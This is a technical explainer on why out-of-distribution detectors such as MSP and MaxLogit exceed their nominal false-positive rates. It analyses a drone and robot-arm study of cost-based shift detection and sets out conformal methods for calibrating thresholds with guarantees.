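CIFAR-10.1 was collected to test whether CIFAR-10 classifiers do as well on new images. According to *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), it contains 2,000 images with the same classes and image size as CIFAR-10, and its creators followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers typically make about twice as many errors on it as on CIFAR-10.

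The creators suspected a change of distribution but could not demonstrate one. *CADet* reports that later researchers found strong evidence for it with two-sample tests, which check whether two collections could plausibly come from the same distribution. No one has identified exactly what differs between the images.

Even a dataset's own training and test images may differ systematically. *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared MNIST's training and test sets and found that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. Chance is a very poor explanation for the difference between the sets ($p = 2.7 \times 10^{-10}$), but the paper's check for harmful changes classed it as harmless. A statistically clear difference can still have little or no effect on a classifier or on the alarm rate.

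Once the distribution has changed, the new inputs are OOD by the formal definition, like the car photographed at night, so an alarm on one of them is strictly speaking correct, not a false positive. But a user who thinks of the new images as ordinary will find the alarm needless. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recommends choosing the threshold from validation data, and states that the resulting rate can be expected only under conditions similar to those in which the data were collected.

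Measured alarm rates for MSP or MaxLogit on a recollected test set, with the threshold fixed beforehand on the original data, are hard to find. To illustrate the possible size of the increase for MSP, suppose a threshold flags 3% of the images a classifier gets right and 25% of those it gets wrong. *Test-Time Training* reports an error rate of 8.9% for a standard network on CIFAR-10, which would make the overall alarm rate 5.0%. If the error rate doubles and nothing else changes, the alarm rate rises to 6.9%. The real rate could be higher, because images the classifier still gets right may also score lower than before.

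AUROC results are at least consistent with this. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors built on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, using several versions of the ImageNet classes as the known data. The detectors separated new classes best from the original ImageNet photographs, less well from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set, and less well still from drawings and other styles (ImageNet-R) or artificially damaged images (ImageNet-C).

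*Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of only 54.35% for MSP when all three of these variants count as in-distribution and the OOD images resemble the known classes. Its classifier was trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Novello and colleagues report 83.3% for MSP on a similar test where only the original kind of photograph counts as in-distribution. The networks may differ, and the drawings and damaged images probably account for much of the drop, so the 54.35% figure is weak evidence about the effect of recollection alone. Still, it shows that a known class in an unfamiliar style can score about as low as a new class. *OpenOOD v1.5* draws the same conclusion from its own tests, in which even the least affected detector, MOS, fell from 72.85% to 66.17%.

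Newer scores may be more sensitive to such changes than MSP. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 images of new classes that otherwise look much like ImageNet, and compared nine detectors on 13 network designs. The newer detectors reacted more strongly to a changed style than to a new class, which was less true of MSP. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but greatly lowered the scores of two newer detectors. MSP is therefore not an especially bad choice if the appearance of ordinary inputs is likely to change, although it raises more false alarms when the change makes the classifier less certain.

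Collecting new calibration data where the detector will be used restores the nominal false-positive rate until conditions there change again.

### Sizes and remedies

Setting the threshold on training data is the only error in carrying out the procedure, while counting alarms per reading is an error in choosing the target. The other causes remain after both errors are corrected. They can also occur together, for example when a small calibration set contains hardly any of the difficult scenes that a robot later faces for minutes at a time.

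| Cause | Size in the examples | Remedy | Made worse by these scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on training data | 5% becomes 12.6% if new scores are half a standard deviation lower (illustration) | A separate calibration set | Probably by MSP, which training raises directly |
| Limited calibration set | With 100 scores, above 5% in 44% of sets and above 8.9% in one set in 20 | More independent scores, or a lower threshold | No |
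| Many inputs an hour | 40% chance of an alarm in ten independent inputs; 36 alarms an hour at 0.1% and ten readings a second | A target for each run or hour, with whole runs as calibration data | No |
| Easy and hard inputs | 41% for the hard tenth when the average is 5% | Separate thresholds for known groups | By MSP for ambiguous and misclassified inputs; by MaxLogit for classes with low logits |
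| New data that differ slightly | 5.0% becomes 6.9% if classification errors double (illustration) | Fresh calibration data from the place of use | By MSP if the classifier becomes less certain, though some newer scores react more |

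## A drone experiment in which both detectors exceeded the rate

Benchmark tables don't report how often a detector with a threshold fixed in advance flags new in-distribution data. Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2021) measured this for MSP and MaxLogit in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They set both detectors to a 5% false-positive rate on a simulated drone's training environments, and both exceeded 5% on new environments from the same distribution.

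Farid, Veer and colleagues (2025) extended the work in a journal article, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts With Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, which added Divyanshu Pachisia as an author. Both versions mainly present a different detector, which uses the robot's measured performance instead of its network's outputs and has a guaranteed limit on false alarms. MSP and MaxLogit are the baselines.

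### A softmax over manoeuvres

The drone is a Parrot Swing, a small hybrid of a quadcopter and a fixed-wing aircraft, and it has to fly through a field of cylindrical obstacles. Its policy is a neural network that takes in a 50-by-50 depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, and chooses from a fixed list of manoeuvres. Farid and colleagues flew each manoeuvre beforehand and recorded the drone's path with a motion-capture system. When the policy picks a manoeuvre, the simulator replays one of the recorded paths for that manoeuvre.

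The network has one logit for each manoeuvre and applies a softmax to them, so MSP and MaxLogit work as they do on an image classifier. But the scores mean something different, because an obstacle field may have several equally safe ways through, whereas a photograph of a dog usually has one correct label. A low MSP shows that the policy does not strongly favour any one manoeuvre, which can happen because none is good or because many are.

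In the training distribution, each environment contains nine obstacles at random positions, 4.5 to 7 metres ahead of the drone and up to 3.5 metres to either side, with at least one gap wide enough to fly through. The cost of a flight depends on the drone's closest distance $d$ to an obstacle:

$$\text{cost} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{30\text{ cm}}\right).$$

A flight's penalty is 0 if it always stays at least 30 cm from obstacles, 0.5 if it passes one at 15 cm, and 1 if it collides.

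Farid and colleagues trained the network in two stages. For each of 10,000 environments, they simulated every manoeuvre and recorded how close it came to an obstacle. They applied a softmax to these distances and trained the network to reproduce the result, so that it would assign higher probabilities to manoeuvres with more clearance. They then used another 10,000 environments to adjust the network further and to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on its expected cost.

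### A shift defined by cost

Formally, any change in the distribution of environments makes the new environments OOD. Farid and colleagues want an alarm only when the shift is task-relevant, meaning that the policy's expected cost is higher on the new distribution than on the training distribution.

The cost-based definition also changes what counts as a false alarm, which is now any alarm when the expected cost has not risen. This includes every alarm on data from the training distribution, where the expected cost is the same by definition, and alarms on new environments that are no harder. A guaranteed limit on false alarms in this broader sense therefore also limits the false-positive rate as defined in the earlier sections.

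### An upper limit on the expected cost

The policy's true expected cost on the training distribution is unknown, because the training set is only a sample. The average cost on the training environments probably underestimates it, since training fitted the policy to them. Farid and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to calculate an upper limit on the true expected cost.

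The theory works with probability distributions over policies. An engineer chooses one distribution, the prior, before looking at the training environments, and training turns it into another, the posterior. If the posterior stays close to the prior, the environments had little influence on the policy, and its average cost on them is a fairly reliable estimate. If it moves far away, the policy may have adapted to peculiarities of those environments. The upper limit $B$ adds a penalty for this to the average training cost $\hat{C}$:

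$$B = \hat{C} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln\dfrac{2\sqrt{m}}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}.$$

$m$ is the number of training environments, and $D$ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far the posterior is from the prior. The true expected cost is at most $B$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With 10,000 environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.033 if the posterior equals the prior and larger otherwise. The drone's first training stage produced the prior, and the second stage used different environments so that the prior would not depend on the second stage's data.

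Older PAC-Bayes limits apply to the average cost of many policies drawn at random from the posterior. To compare such a limit with the drone's performance in new environments, the drone would have to try many policies there, but it flies through each environment only once. Farid and colleagues therefore use a "derandomised" version, which applies to a single policy drawn once from the posterior and then kept.

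For the drone, $B$ was 0.222 with $\delta = 0.01$. In the extended version, Farid and colleagues estimate the true expected cost at 0.149 from 50,000 held-out environments. If both figures describe the same policy, $B$ was about 0.07 above the estimated cost, which is fairly close for a guarantee about a neural network.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to pick up mugs. A grasp has a cost of 0 if the arm lifts the mug by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise, so the average cost is the failure rate. The limit for this policy was 0.1, after training on 500 mugs with $\delta = 0.01$. The formula above cannot give a limit that low, because with 500 mugs the penalty alone is at least 0.14. But the proof derives the formula from a tighter inequality, which allows a limit of 0.1 if the arm failed on no more than about 3% of the training mugs. Farid and colleagues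 presumably used that inequality or something similar.

### How many failures raise an alarm

The detector compares $B$ with the average cost on a batch of $n$ new environments. This average can be high by bad luck, so the detector adds a margin. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $n$ independent costs between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by $\gamma$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. Setting this probability to a second error allowance, $\delta'$, and solving for $\gamma$ gives the margin. If $\hat{C}'$ is the average cost of the batch, the detector raises an alarm when

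$$\hat{C}' - B - \gamma > 0, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

The left-hand side is also a lower limit on how much the expected cost has risen, and this limit is correct with probability at least $1 - \delta - \delta'$. For a total error of 5%, the allowances can be $\delta = 0.01$ for the training limit and $\delta' = 0.04$ for the batch. With ten environments, the margin is then

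$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 25}{20}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.219}{20}} \approx 0.40.$$

For the robot arm, the average cost has to exceed $0.1 + 0.401 = 0.501$ to trigger the alarm, so five failures in ten grasps are just too few and six are needed. For the drone, the average cost has to exceed 0.623, which would correspond to an average closest distance of about 11 cm if every flight came within 30 cm of an obstacle.

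Larger batches need a smaller margin. For the robot arm, with the same error allowances, the numbers are as follows.

| Grasps in the batch | Margin | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 3 (75%) |
| 10 | 0.40 | 6 (60%) |
| 20 | 0.28 | 8 (40%) |
| 100 | 0.13 | 23 (23%) |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 141 (14.1%) |

A very harmful shift can therefore raise an alarm quickly. When Farid and colleagues replaced the arm's mugs with bowls, four bowls were enough to raise an alarm. Mugs from the training distribution raised none.

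They describe a second method, based on a p-value, which is the probability of an average cost at least as high as the observed one if the expected cost has not risen. Their upper limit on the p-value is $e^{-2n(\hat{C}' - B)^2}$ when $\hat{C}'$ is above $B$, and the method raises an alarm when this limit is below 0.05. This is equivalent to the earlier rule with $\delta' = 0.05$, so the margin for ten environments is 0.387 instead of 0.401, and five failed grasps are enough to raise an alarm. As expected, the two methods performed similarly in the experiments. The 5% does not include the 1% chance that $B$ is too low, so the total error allowance is 6%.

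### The price of the margin

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1, so its margin is larger than necessary for many of them. A grasp either succeeds or fails, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated exactly from the binomial distribution. If the arm fails 10% of the time, the highest rate that $B$ allows, the chance of six or more failures in ten is only 0.015%, far below the permitted 4%. Lowering the threshold to four failures would raise the false-alarm rate to 1.3%, which still meets the guarantee.

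| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm at 6 failures in 10 | Chance of an alarm at 4 failures in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 35% |
| 50% | 38% | 83% |
| 70% | 85% | 99% |

If the arm's failure rate triples from 10% to 30%, the published rule misses the change in about 95% of batches, while the binomial rule misses it in 65%. The drone's costs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the binomial calculation does not apply to them directly.

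Some real flights show how much the margin $\gamma$ matters. Farid and colleagues flew the drone through ten environments with narrower gaps than in training and report a value of −0.11 for $\hat{C}' - B - \gamma$. Adding back $B = 0.222$ and $\gamma = 0.401$ gives an average cost of about 0.51, more than three times the expected cost of 0.149 estimated in simulation. The detector that uses this difference still raised no alarm. The p-value method raised none either, because it gave a confidence of at least 81% that the cost had risen and an alarm requires 95%. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors are conservative for moderate shifts.

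### The "unknown" verdict

The conference version has two outcomes, alarm and no alarm. The extended version adds a lower limit on the expected training cost, $B_{\text{low}}$, which is the average training cost minus the penalty. With this limit, the detector can return three outcomes.

| Average cost of the batch | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Above $B + \gamma$ | Out-of-distribution |
| At or below $B_{\text{low}} - \gamma$ | Within distribution |
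| In between | Unknown |

"Unknown" means that the batch doesn't provide enough evidence either way at the chosen error rates. Without this verdict, a user might wrongly take the absence of an alarm in a batch of ten as evidence that performance is normal.

The name "within distribution" is misleading, because the detector gives a batch this label only when there is strong evidence that the expected cost is lower than in training. Environments drawn from the training distribution have the same expected cost as in training, so if both error limits are 5%, the detector can label a batch of them "within distribution" at most 5% of the time and "out-of-distribution" at most 5% of the time. It must therefore label such batches "unknown" at least 90% of the time.

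With small batches and a low training cost, the favourable verdict can be impossible. $B_{\text{low}}$ cannot exceed $B$, which was 0.1 for the arm and 0.222 for the drone, so subtracting a margin of 0.40 gives a negative number. An average cost cannot be negative, so even ten perfect grasps would give the verdict "unknown". If $B_{\text{low}}$ were as high as 0.1, the arm would still need at least 161 successful grasps in a row for a favourable verdict.

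Accepting more errors shrinks the margin only slowly. In one series of tests, Farid and colleagues raised $\delta'$ in steps from 0.24 to 0.54 and found that the detector returned "unknown" less often. For a batch of ten, even $\delta' = 0.54$ leaves a margin of 0.18. In other tests, they raised the typical cost by penalising the drone at greater distances from the obstacles. When the expected cost in the new environments was then 0.6 lower than in training, the detector labelled over 95% of batches "within distribution".

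### What the guarantee limits

When the expected cost has not risen, the theorem limits the detector's false-alarm rate to $\delta + \delta'$ over the whole process of drawing training environments, training a policy and drawing a batch. For a fixed policy, the limit depends on $B$. If $B$ is at least as high as the true expected cost, which has a probability of at least 99%, the false-alarm rate is at most $\delta'$, or 4%. If $B$ is too low, the theorem gives no limit for that policy.

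For the drone, the actual rate should be lower still. If the true expected cost is 0.149, an ordinary batch of ten raises an alarm only if its average cost exceeds that by 0.474. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most 1.1%.

The conference version of Farid and colleagues' paper correctly describes the false-positive rate as the rate at which the detector flags data from the training distribution. A remark in the extended version wrongly suggests that the theorem limits the share of alarms that are false. That share also depends on how often the cost really rises, so if harmful shifts are rare, most alarms can be false even though the guarantee holds.

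The extended version also gives a limit on false negatives, but only for wrong "within distribution" verdicts. A harmful shift that gets the verdict "unknown" raises no alarm, so it is also a miss in the sense used here, and the theorem doesn't limit how often this happens.

The theorem requires independent environments, a cost between 0 and 1 that the robot can measure after each attempt, and a training limit calculated as described. It needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. When Farid and colleagues set the lower limit on the change in cost to be correct 90% of the time, it held more than 90% of the time in simulations with at least 100,000 batches.

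### The excess on new training-distribution environments

For the main comparison, Farid and colleagues varied the number of obstacles and the size of the gaps to create easier and harder settings. They drew 2,000 batches of ten environments for each setting, including the unchanged training distribution, and recorded the share of batches that each detector flagged. For MSP and MaxLogit, they averaged each batch's ten scores and compared the average with a threshold.

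Farid and colleagues write in the conference version that both baselines exceeded the 5% false-positive rate on the training distribution. The rates appear only as points on a graph, not as numbers in the text of either version. The text therefore does not show whether the excess was a fraction of a percentage point or large enough to make the detectors useless.

A small excess could easily be due to chance. One set of 10,000 training environments contains 1,000 separate batches of ten. If the threshold came from 1,000 batch averages, its true false-positive rate would have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Measuring the rate on 2,000 new batches adds a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which brings the combined figure to about 0.8, so a measured rate of 6.5% would be unremarkable. Even with a correct procedure, each detector would exceed 5% about half the time, and both would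 exceed it between a quarter and half of the time, depending on how closely their scores are related. Knowing only that both were above 5% is therefore weak evidence of a problem, though a rate of 10% or more would be strong evidence.

The way Farid and colleagues set the thresholds could also have caused a real excess. They chose the thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate "for the training environments", which suggests that they used environments on which they had trained the policy. Those environments tend to score higher than new ones, and averaging makes this problem worse. If single scores follow a normal distribution and new environments score a tenth of a standard deviation lower, the false-positive rate of a detector that checks one environment at a time rises from 5% to 6.1%. The average of ten scores has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, so the same gap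 is relatively larger and the rate rises to 9.2%. If the gap is half the standard deviation of single scores, the rate for batches of ten is about 47%.

It is also unclear whether the 5% refers to single environments or to batches. If scores were normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of single scores would flag almost no averages of ten, because high scores in a batch usually offset low ones. But if a few scores are extremely low, applying that threshold to averages can cause too many alarms. Suppose 96% of environments have an MSP between 0.98 and 1, and the other 4% have an MSP of 0.30. The 5th percentile is then about 0.98. A single low score pulls its batch's average down to 0.93 or less, which raises an alarm, and $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or 34%, of batches contain at least one low score.

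The text of the extended version doesn't explain how the thresholds were set or the scores combined, so it doesn't settle which of these explanations is right. Farid and colleagues have published their code, and repeating the comparison with a held-out calibration set of batch averages would test this directly. Until then, the experiment supports a narrower claim than its wording suggests: setting MSP and MaxLogit to 5% on training environments did not guarantee a 5% rate on new ones. It doesn't show that they would exceed the rate with a threshold set properly on held-out data.

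### Four obstacles instead of nine

One of the new settings had four randomly placed obstacles instead of nine. The drone's expected cost was only 0.02 lower than in training. The two versions give different detection rates for this setting.

| Detector | Batches flagged, conference version | Batches flagged, extended version |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.7% | 100% |
| MaxLogit | 50.9% | 98.6% |
| Farid and colleagues' detectors | 0.1% | 0.1% |

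These alarms are a separate finding from the excess on the training distribution. Fields with four obstacles come from a different distribution than fields with nine, so the batches are OOD by the formal definition, and MSP flagged them correctly. By the same definition, the paper's own detectors failed, with a miss rate of 99.9%. The alarms are false positives only if an alarm is supposed to mean that the expected cost has risen.

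For a drone operator, the cost-based definition is probably more useful, because stopping the drone when its surroundings have become emptier serves no purpose. But the paper's methods receive the measured cost of all ten flights, which defines a correct alarm in this test, while MSP and MaxLogit receive only the network's outputs. It would be surprising if the outputs alone tracked the cost as closely.

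Across the other settings, MSP and MaxLogit also flagged environments easier than those in training. Where the cost had risen only moderately, they flagged more batches than the paper's methods did. This sensitivity is of limited use if the same detectors flag nearly every batch in a harmless setting, because users then can't tell from an alarm whether the change matters.

MaxLogit's rate nearly doubled between the two versions, although the change in cost and the rate of the paper's own detectors stayed the same. The published descriptions don't explain the difference. Retraining the policy could account for it, since separately trained networks can differ in the level and spread of their logits. A change in how the threshold was set could also account for it. Either way, 98.6% should not be read as a stable property of MaxLogit on this task.

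The labels used in the first training stage may explain why MSP in particular reacted so strongly to a harmless change, though this is an inference that Farid and colleagues did not test. The network learned to reproduce a softmax of the distances between each manoeuvre and the nearest obstacle. Suppose there are three manoeuvres, and in a crowded field their distances are 3, 0 and 0, in arbitrary units. The softmax of these distances is 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, so a well-trained network has an MSP of 0.91. In an open field where all three distances are 3, the MSP is 0.33. The second field is safer, but its score is much lower. With four obstacles instead of nine, more fields would be open like the second, and averaging over ten fields would make the drop in MSP easy to detect.

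A completely blocked field, with distances of 0, 0 and 0, also has an MSP of 0.33. MSP would therefore trigger the same warning whether every manoeuvre is safe or every one ends in a collision.

MaxLogit is harder to predict, because the cross-entropy loss doesn't determine the level of the logits. If a network's logits equal the distances, the top logit is 3 in both the crowded and the open field, so MaxLogit doesn't change. Another network might produce logits that always average zero. The crowded field then has logits of 2, −1 and −1, the open field has 0, 0 and 0, and MaxLogit drops from 2 to 0. Both networks reproduce the training labels perfectly. This could be one reason MaxLogit's results differed so much between the two versions while MSP's were high in both.

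The second training stage may have changed the outputs, so the real scores might not follow these examples closely. A simple test would be to count the safe manoeuvres in each simulated environment and check whether MSP falls as that number rises.

### Wind

Farid and colleagues also flew the real drone with a fan blowing across its path, running ten flights at each setting. The obstacles had the same distribution as in training, and the wind reached about 5 metres per second. As the wind increased, both of their methods gave higher confidence that the cost had risen, and both raised an alarm at the strongest setting. Neither raised an alarm without wind, so moving from simulation to a real drone did not by itself count as a harmful shift.

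The policy could not detect the wind, because its only input was an artificial depth image that Farid and colleagues generated from the obstacle positions recorded by the motion-capture system. The same obstacle field therefore produced the same image, logits and softmax outputs in still air and in a strong wind. The wind affected only the flight that followed. Each manoeuvre is a fixed sequence of commands, so the drone doesn't correct its path when it is blown off course.

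Farid and colleagues point out that a detector that uses only the policy's output, such as MSP or MaxLogit, could not detect this change. Changing the threshold would not help. A detector that flags 5% of batches in still air will also flag 5% in the wind, so it will miss 95% of the windy batches. Lowering the false-positive rate would raise the miss rate further.

The cost-based detector can find such changes because it needs no information about their cause, but only after the drone has completed its flights and measured how close it came to the obstacles. By the time the detector raised an alarm at the drone's limit of 0.623, the drone would already have had several near misses or collisions. MSP and MaxLogit are available as soon as the network has processed the image, before the drone starts its manoeuvre. Farid and colleagues suggest basing future versions of their detector on predicted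 costs, so that it could raise an alarm before a robot fails.

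## Calibrating the same scores with a guarantee

Despite the results of the drone experiment, MSP and MaxLogit can keep to a 5% false-positive rate on average, as any score can, if the engineer sets the threshold on suitable held-out data. This guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that compares each new score with the scores of held-out data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software library for setting such thresholds, describes the guarantee as largely independent of the model that produces the scores.

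### The conformal p-value

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of the calibration set and $S$ the score of a new input, with low values suspicious as before. The conformal p-value of the new input is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le S\}}{n + 1}.$$

If 30 of 999 calibration scores are at or below the new score, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 3.1%. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at most the nominal rate $\alpha$.

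The proof that this works takes only a few lines. Suppose that the new input is in-distribution, that the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, and that no two are equal. Sort all $n+1$ scores from lowest to highest and let $R$ be the position of the new one. By exchangeability, $R$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $n+1$. The p-value is $R/(n+1)$, and therefore

$$P(p \le \alpha) = P\big(R \le \alpha(n+1)\big) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

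where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Ties do no harm, because the p-value counts equal scores as if they were lower, which can only make it larger and alarms rarer.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network, the number of classes or the shape of the score distribution. However, the score function must be fixed without using the calibration data, a condition that *ConfHit* (2026) includes in its definition of the p-value. Training images therefore can't be used for calibration.

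A nominal rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration scores. With 19, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, and the detector raises an alarm only if the new score is below all of them. With 18, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, so the detector can never raise an alarm.

For 100 or 1,000 scores, the conformal rule gives the thresholds described earlier, the 5th and the 50th lowest score. It gives a different threshold when $\alpha n$ is not a whole number. With 50 scores, $\alpha n$ is 2.5, and rounding up to the 3rd lowest score gives an average false-positive rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. The conformal rule rounds $0.05 \times 51 = 2.55$ down to 2, so it uses the 2nd lowest score and the average rate is 3.9%.

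Farid and colleagues could have applied the rule to their drone by treating each batch of ten environments as one input and its average MSP or MaxLogit as the score. With 1,000 batches from environments not used in training, setting the threshold at the 50th lowest average would have given a false-positive rate of 50/1,001, averaged over such calibration sets. Either baseline's rate might still have exceeded 5% by chance, but not by much.

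### A guarantee for the calibration set at hand

The proof averages over calibration sets as well as new inputs. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), Bates, Candès and colleagues object that this average means little to a company with only one clean dataset.

A lower threshold gives a stronger promise. Take 100 independent calibration scores and use the 2nd lowest as the threshold. The true false-positive rate $R_{\text{true}}$ exceeds 5% only if fewer than two of the 100 scores came from the lowest 5% of the distribution, so

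$$P(R_{\text{true}} \le 0.05) = 1 - 0.95^{100} - 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.963.$$

About 96% of engineers who follow this rule get a detector that keeps to 5%. The same sum gives the other rows.

| Threshold among 100 scores | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate is at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.0% | 99.4% |
| 2nd lowest | 2.0% | 96.3% |
| 3rd lowest | 3.0% | 88.2% |
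| 4th lowest | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| 5th lowest | 5.0% | 56.4% |

The guarantee leads to more misses. In the earlier example of bell curves centred on 4 and 2, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 2% raises the miss rate from 36% to 52%. More calibration data avoids most of this increase. With 1,000 scores, setting the threshold at the 39th lowest keeps the true false-positive rate at or below 5% with a probability of about 96%. The false-positive rate then averages 3.9%, and the miss rate at 3.9% is 41%.

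Bates and colleagues credit this calculation to earlier work. It covers one nominal rate, chosen in advance. They extended it to all rates at once, so that an engineer can choose the rate after looking at the calibration scores. They find numbers $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the $i$-th lowest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1 is below $b_i$ for every $i$ simultaneously. They then replace the p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$.

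With 1,000 scores and $\delta = 0.1$, the version by Bates and colleagues based on the Simes inequality raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The paper's formula for a better-known inequality (DKWM) would raise the lowest p-value to 0.040, although the paper reports "> 0.1". The difference matters because alarms depend on the lowest p-values. For an alarm at 5% with 90% confidence, the Simes version requires a score below the 33rd lowest of the 1,000, whereas an engineer who commits to 5% beforehand can use the 41st lowest. Bates and colleagues also give a simulation-based version that is less conservative when the calibration set is large.

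The same numbers give an upper limit on the false-positive rate at every threshold. In a simulated example with 1,000 calibration points, flagging all scores below −0.5 produces less than 2.5% false positives, with 90% confidence. An engineer could plot this limit against the threshold for MSP and MaxLogit and read off the maximum false-positive rate at each threshold.

### Testing many inputs against one calibration set

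P-values that share a calibration set are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be high, every new input gets a p-value that is too low. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard test of whether a whole batch is in-distribution. The test adds up $-2 \log p$ over the batch and flags the batch when the sum is too large for independent p-values. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the test's false-positive rate is 20.5% instead of 5%, and one calibration set in ten gives a rate above 71.7%.

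The problem is minor for small batches. The paper's large-sample formula gives about 5.8% for a batch of ten with 100 calibration scores. The paper also derives a corrected test. Scoring whole batches, as suggested above for the drone, avoids the problem.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of alarms that are false, even with the dependence among p-values. A user collects $m$ inputs, sorts their p-values, and finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th lowest is at most $r\alpha/m$. The user then flags the $r$ inputs with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms is at most $\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets.

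This procedure addresses the problem that most alarms are false when anomalies are rare, but it needs a lot of calibration data. Suppose ten of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the engineer has 1,000 calibration scores. No p-value can be below 1/1,001, so the condition $p \le r \times 0.05/1{,}000$ requires at least 20 inputs to share that lowest value. The ten anomalies therefore cannot raise an alarm by themselves, however low they score. The engineer needs 19,999 calibration scores before a single input can raise an alarm alone.

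### Whole episodes

A robot that checks its detector many times during a task needs a limit on the chance of any false alarm before the task ends. Setting the threshold from the lowest score in each calibration run provides this limit. The detector raises an alarm during a run exactly when the run's lowest score falls below the threshold, so if the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, the proof for single inputs applies unchanged.

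Robotics researchers now use this method widely, mostly with scores where high values are suspicious, so they take the maximum. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) uses the scores of complete successful runs to calibrate STAC, a detector that checks whether a robot's planned actions stay consistent over time. The probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run is then at most the nominal rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) restates the result, and *ENCP* (2026) uses one score per episode for robots that follow spoken or written directions.

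Some papers omit the correction for a finite calibration set. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain empirical quantile, so it calls its error rate approximate. With 20 calibration episodes and a nominal rate of 10%, a plain quantile can give an average false-positive rate of 3/21, or 14%, while the conformal rule gives 2/21, or 9.5%.

The method detects fewer OOD readings, because the lowest of many ordinary readings is much lower than a typical one. In the bell-curve example, suppose an episode has 100 independent readings. A 5% false-alarm rate per reading puts the threshold at 2.36 and catches 64% of OOD readings, but 99.4% of ordinary episodes then contain a false alarm. Reducing that to 5% of episodes requires a threshold of 0.72, which catches only 10% of OOD readings. If the unfamiliar situation lasts for ten readings, there is still a 65% chance of detecting it. The loss is smaller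 when successive readings resemble each other, since the lowest of them is then less extreme.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the single threshold simple but conservative and also describes one that varies with time. If MSP always dips when a drone has to choose between two gaps, a constant threshold must stay below that dip for the whole flight. A varying threshold follows the average score at each moment, and the engineer uses the largest departure from that average in each run to calibrate how far below it the threshold sits. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) computes the average from one set of runs and the departures from another, so that the second set stays exchangeable with new runs.

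The rates in these studies are high compared with a 5% target. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* averages its results over nominal rates of 15%, 20% and 25% per run, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses 10%.

### Combining several scores

MSP and MaxLogit miss different inputs, so a user may want an alarm when either score is low. If each detector has a 5% false-positive rate, the combined rate can reach 10%. Adding the scores can also fail. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two scores that are independent and normally distributed around 0 on ordinary data. If an OOD input raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their sum has the same distribution as on ordinary data, so it can't be used to detect the input.

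Their method computes a conformal p-value for each of $K$ scores and sorts them. It raises an alarm if, for any $i$, the $i$-th lowest p-value is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\, i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/j}.$$

The sum in the denominator makes the limit hold however strongly the scores depend on one another. The allowance $\epsilon$ accounts for random variation in the calibration set. A larger $\epsilon$ reduces detections but requires fewer calibration examples. For MSP and MaxLogit with $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the detector raises an alarm if either p-value is at most 0.83% or both are at most 1.67%. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets.

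Magesh and colleagues combined up to 11 scores. These were the energy score and, for each of several layers, a Mahalanobis distance and a Gram score, which measures unusual correlations between activations. The table gives the share of OOD images detected at a 10% false-positive rate, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Each range covers four OOD sets.

| Score | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
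| Energy | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| All combined | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

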